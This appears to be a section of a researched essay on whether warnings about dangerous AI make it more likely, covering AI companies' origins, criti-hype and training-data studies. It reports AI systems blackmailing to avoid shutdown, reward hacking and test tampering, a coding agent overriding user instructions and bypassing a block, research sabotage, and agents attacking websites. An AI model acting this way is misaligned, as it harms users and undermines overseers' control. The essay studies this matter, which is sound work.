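The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause would not prove it wrong. In this it resembles Armstrong's oracle, whose answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. The forecasters want a pause. In July 2026 they published a second scenario, AI 2040, with the policy proposals that Kokotajlo had promised. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a ban on runaway AI self-improvement that each can verify, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040.

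### Did fear of AI help to build it?

The charge that warnings speed up AI is older than *AI 2027*. Its best-known advocate is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. According to Altman, he had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The record supports much of this account, though Altman may have been teasing a critic, and the head of an AI company has an interest in suggesting that his opponents share the responsibility.

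Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The New York Times reported that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel put £1.4 million into DeepMind, and Google bought the company in 2014.

Fear of Google then helped to produce OpenAI. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Three months earlier, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

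Anthropic came out of OpenAI in the same way. Its founders left in 2020 and 2021, partly over how to develop AI safely. Jaan Tallinn led their first funding round, which raised $124 million. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky and had also invested early in DeepMind. Safety research also contributed to the products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used this method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

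But others were building the technology without any such fear. Google started its own deep-learning group in 2011, and in 2012 three researchers in Toronto showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. Facebook and Baidu set up laboratories soon afterwards. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cheap computing and the money to be made from AI would presumably have attracted companies even without the warnings.

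People who feared AI probably made today's systems arrive sooner, perhaps by a few years. OpenAI committed to very large models earlier than most of its rivals, and Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but didn't release it to the public until ChatGPT's success put pressure on it to do so. Still, AGI would probably be built eventually even without the people who feared it.

The belief that comes closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy here is that somebody will build AGI regardless. In 2015 it was unclear whether this was true, but people acted on it and brought it closer to being true. The prediction of catastrophe has not come true. Building AI sooner leaves less time to make it safe, but many of the people and companies that sped it up also produced much of the safety research. Nobody knows whether that research outweighs the lost time.

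### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Other critics think that doom stories help AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and merely replaces the benefits with dangers. He thought that *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, and similar works accepted the industry's claims about how well it could manipulate people without checking them.

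The criticism soon reached AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that the letter spread hype about imaginary powerful minds and distracted from the people and companies responsible for harm today. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many critics thought it looked like advertising.

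The suspicion had some basis. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of the harm it might do. The decision drew a lot of publicity, and when the company released the model nine months later, little happened.

The claim that warnings inflate what AI can do has become less plausible. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Anthropic's Claude could speed up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. He also reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Some of the dangers have also become real. A swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that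 carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sceptic could reasonably disagree when Kokotajlo and colleagues insisted in 2025 that talk of superintelligence was "not just hype". That is much harder now, although it doesn't follow that AI will destroy humanity.

But even an accurate warning can be profitable. A technology's danger may attract investors, and a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. However, the companies have not consistently supported such rules. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following year.

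Bender and Gebru's other complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of immediate harms such as bias, or a source of benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

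In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. These results are good evidence against the idea that the public can worry more about one risk only by worrying less about another. They are weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time and space. A few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. The experiments did not test the central claim about criti-hype, which is that frightening headlines make people think AI is more capable or AI companies are more valuable.

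### Fiction and policy

Stories about dangerous machines are much older than AI companies. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, one of the Cambridge researchers who warned about the race narrative, surveyed more than 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They grouped the themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope of using AI to dominate others is matched with the fear that it will rise up against its makers.

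The British public knows these stories and mostly dislikes them. *Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, reports a nationally representative survey on eight common narratives. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many also felt that they had no control over how AI developed. This gives some support to Huang's worry about forecasts that seem inevitable, although the survey did not show that stories caused the feeling.

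*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which the Royal Society published with Cave and Dihal's research centre in 2018, warns that extreme stories can misinform the public, encourage false hopes and fears, and affect research funding and regulation. The research provides strong evidence about what the stories contain and how people react to them, but much less about whether they have changed a particular law or budget.

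The best-documented case of a film influencing policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

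The film clearly led to the question, and the question to a review, but the directive might have been issued without it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about these weaknesses since 1967, and teenage hackers carried out a wave of real break-ins in the summer of 1983. The screenwriters had also consulted Ware, so the film brought an expert's warning to a president who might never have read a technical report. The frightening story led to precautions rather than the disaster it depicted, though it probably affected when the government acted and how much attention the president gave the problem more than it affected what experts thought needed doing.

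### When a heeded warning looks wrong

The usual example of the preparedness paradox is the year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies spent several years repairing their systems, which cost about $100 billion in the United States alone, according to the Commerce Department. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

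Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared late or spent much less, as had many American schools and small businesses, yet they too had few serious failures. This gave sceptics a better argument than the quiet night alone. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

Defenders of the repairs reply that countries which spent little often depended less on computers and benefited from corrections that suppliers had already made for richer customers. Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, has pointed to serious faults that engineers found and fixed beforehand. Some faults that they missed caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.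 Both sides are probably partly right, in that the large systems that banks and utilities relied on needed the work, while much of the late spending on less important systems achieved little.

People could have this argument because some countries and organisations prepared more than others. There may be no such comparison for superintelligence. If governments paused AI development and no disaster followed, nobody could observe what would have happened without the pause. Evidence would have to come from smaller failures, such as models that misbehave in tests or agents that escape their developers' control.

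### Are the warnings slowing anything down?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares the bill's maximum prison term of 20 years to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill has not become law. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that when the bill appeared, the Senate was in recess and most politicians were busy with other things.

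Later that month, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. Kokotajlo, who had written a scenario in which Congress investigates an AI company, gave evidence about real AI companies. He told the senators that he saw about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and his colleagues moved that forecast earlier.

The warnings were only partly responsible for all this. The hearing, titled *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, came after the attack on Hugging Face and news that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website. Without those incidents, senators might have ignored the witnesses, as Congress had mostly ignored earlier warnings. But years of warnings meant that people were ready to explain the incidents and propose remedies.

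The Trump administration has been less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that alarm without solutions was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). But he also said that AI companies must take responsibility for the risks they create, and that the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Such a system would be a small step towards the cooperation that critics of the race narrative want, though it would not slow development.

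In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Even if those warnings began as marketing, they are now a legal risk. A victory for the nonprofits would be the clearest case so far of warnings restraining AI development, but executives at other companies might also stop voicing their fears publicly.

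## Do stories about dangerous AI make AI models behave worse?

Stories about dangerous AI might also affect AI systems directly, through their training data. Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers, research papers on how AI could deceive people, and warnings such as *AI 2027*. Some researchers suspect that models pick up the behaviour these works describe, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Merton's bank failed because depositors believed the rumour, but a story in the training data could do harm even if no AI developer believes it. This claim is easier to test than claims about an AI race, because researchers can train the same model twice on different text.

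### How a model might learn from stories

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across an enormous amount of text. Midtraining continues this for a shorter time on selected text. The result, a base model, can continue any document but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it that role through example conversations and rewards for good answers. Many recent models also get reasoning training, which rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming.

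Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, drew attention to the problem in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. To predict text about AI, a model has to learn how AIs in that text usually act. When developers then give the model the role of an AI, it may act the same way. Turner wanted AI companies to measure the effect and, if it was strong, change their training data quickly.

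He later called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely matches what people had predicted online. He acknowledged that this could also be because the predictions were right, or because researchers look only for what they expect.

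In the clearest real case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments during training. It even mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company that the experimenters had made up. Anthropic thought this happened probably because the model had trained on transcripts of those experiments, and the company had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. This shows that a model can copy a bad AI described in its training data. But the transcripts were of an earlier Claude, so they were much closer to the new model's own role than a science fiction story about a robot would be.

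Connecting a model's behaviour to fiction is harder. Turner cited an analysis of one model's stated wish to keep running, in which the most influential passage was a script about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a comment on Turner's post, Bronson Schoen, who also studies misaligned AI, pointed out that the next most influential passage was about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. A model can learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing HAL from its training data might make little difference.

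### The case that later training matters more

The AI Futures Project had reason to take an interest, since its scenario *AI 2027* is exactly the kind of text that Turner was worried about. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. For example, Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, although the internet is full of stories about robots that behave otherwise. It also seems to share its makers' interest in animal rights, which is uncommon in ordinary text.

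They expect future misalignment to come mainly from training that rewards success at hard tasks. Their example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users told it not to. When the users blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get around the block. Editing the file was the easiest way to finish the task, which explains the behavior without any story about evil AI.

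The AI Futures Project also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of training text. If later experiments showed that the danger was real, it would want companies to clean up their data rather than have everyone stop discussing misalignment. Turner agrees, and at Kokotajlo's request he added a disclaimer saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and that self-censorship would make no noticeable difference among trillions of tokens.

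Both sides of the debate cite an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2025. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested whether a model can pick up reward hacking from documents that discuss it but contain no examples to copy. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude often does this and another in which it never does. In the largest model of their main series, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the first set, and the researchers could not explain why.

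Realistic post-training then removed almost all of the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, and left only slight increases in milder cheating. The AI Futures Project stresses this result and notes that documents added so late in training stand out far more than text scattered through pretraining. But Hu and colleagues also took models that showed very little reward-seeking after post-training and put them through an exercise that encouraged reward hacking. The models trained on documents about Claude cheating ended up seeking rewards substantially more than the others, so post-training may have hidden a tendency to seek rewards without removing it.

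### Four models that read different text

A stronger test has to vary a model's training text from the beginning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens per model, and midtraining used another 50 billion.

The researchers trained the baseline model on ordinary text. For another model, they filtered out most text about AI and text about hostile non-human minds, together about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two models on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents imitated research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. That 1% is about as much text as 40,000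 novels, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a single story.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers used the rest, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

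| Training text | Misaligned answers, covered questions | Misaligned answers, held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures after post-training are for models that had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

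Before post-training, the results on the covered questions fit Turner's hypothesis, but the evidence for harm is weaker than it looks. A model that picked answers at random would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the bad documents only moved the model from slightly better than chance to chance. They had no effect on the held-out questions. Filtering made a bigger difference, but it removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as frightening text, so it's unclear which removal mattered. The good documents had by far the largest effect, and they also affected the held-out questions.

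The result after post-training counts against the hypothesis. The model whose training included examples of bad behaviour throughout gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. If this is right, frightening stories could be a self-defeating prophecy, leading models to behave better after post-training.

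But timing seems to matter. When the researchers added the bad documents only in midtraining or only at the very end, the base models gave misaligned answers 67% and 74% of the time, more often than chance can explain. After post-training, the rates were 42% and 43%, still worse than the baseline. This is the study's best evidence that text about misaligned AI can do lasting harm, but it took a high concentration of such text late in training, and stories on the internet don't normally reach a model that way.

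The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of the odd differences may be due to chance. Their post-training was also simple and mostly aimed at other dangers, such as people misusing the model. OLMo 2, a public model of about the same size that was not trained on the good documents, gave misaligned answers to only 8% of the covered questions under the same instruction. Better ordinary training may therefore achieve as much as the good documents did.

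### The test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model released in 2025. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training.

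On Tice's two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The order mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The aligned-AI copy did better in a blackmail test, while the misaligned-AI copy did better in a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

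OpenAI suggested that both kinds of document make misalignment more salient to the model, which helps it learn good behaviour from later training. If so, a story's moral would matter less than whether it raises the subject. Alternatively, the models may have learned from the documents to recognise safety tests, in which case they may only have appeared to behave better.

Tice was more hopeful about these results. The gap on the two-choice questions had persisted through extensive reasoning training, and the documents seemed to help in some of the agent tests they most resembled. The team had spent only about three days making the documents, for a narrower purpose, so better ones might do more. But Tice agreed that most of the effect probably came from making the subject salient rather than from giving the model a good or bad character. This explanation counts against self-fulfilling misalignment,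 at least for models with this much reasoning training.

### Claude and blackmail

Anthropic has come closest to blaming fiction for a real model's behaviour. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. In a typical test, the model learns from a company's email that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behaviour.

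They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, which made this unlikely. They concluded that the safety training had left a gap, because almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test had Claude act as an agent with tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would act. A related test supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the effect of the safety training seemed to depend mainly on the name. But the rate was still quite high when the name was Claude.

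The researchers then gave models fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that text about AI can improve how a model acts in a situation the text does not describe. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

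The work by Kutasov and colleagues is much weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. They wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories, and they did not test this by training a model without science fiction or with more of it. The success of training on good stories does not show that science fiction was the cause, because training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well. Those conversations were not stories about AI, yet they reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%. Pretraining text also contains many human blackmailers, from whom a model could learn to blackmail.

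Anthropic was less careful in public. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". The Euronews headline was stronger still: *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

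### Filtering bad stories or adding good ones

Developers worried about this effect can remove training text about bad AI or add text about good AI. In Tice's experiment, adding good text worked much better than removing bad text. Doing both gave the best result after post-training, with 7% misaligned answers, only slightly better than the 9% from adding alone. The added documents often showed an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, which a model that reads nothing about AI never sees. Adding documents lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by two to four percentage points.

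Commenters on Turner's post raised another drawback of filtering. People hope to use AI for safety research, and a model that knows nothing about misalignment would be less useful for it. The better case for filtering concerns practical information, and it holds whether or not models imitate what they read. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI security, told Transformer that a model that hasn't read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and would therefore be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch.

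A compromise is to keep the stories but label them as good or bad, so that the model learns about bad behaviour without treating it as its own. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserting short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, many of them harmful. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text according to a set of values. Models with up to 3 billion parameters then made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Neither adding the comments only in midtraining nor filtering out the harmful documents had this effect. By contrast, Tice and colleagues had found that adding good documents late in training gave most of the benefit, so the best timing may depend on the kind of text.

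Stories about good AI don't always improve a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues also tried classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These were far less effective than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's stories may have succeeded because they were about the AI's own decisions and explained the reasons for them, or because Anthropic's models were more capable.

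The documents also seem to work better when post-training reinforces them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained a set of intended values, then fine-tuned them on conversations that put those values into practice. In tests where a model could do harm to avoid being replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. OpenAI's models had no safety training after training on their documents, which may be one reason the documents had so little effect.

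Even then, later training can easily undo the effect. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents set in a fictional world, where AIs that assign crews to trading voyages follow a fair-allocation charter even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit above the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about the charter would not have revealed the change.

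The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. But bad lessons from pretraining may be as easy to undo as good ones. A model trained on text about profit-seeking AIs chose profit 92% of the time, and the same small number of contrary examples cut this to 46%. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that post-training usually overrides pretraining in the situations it covers. Stories about dangerous AI are more likely to matter in situations that post-training didn't cover, as Anthropic thinks happened with blackmail.
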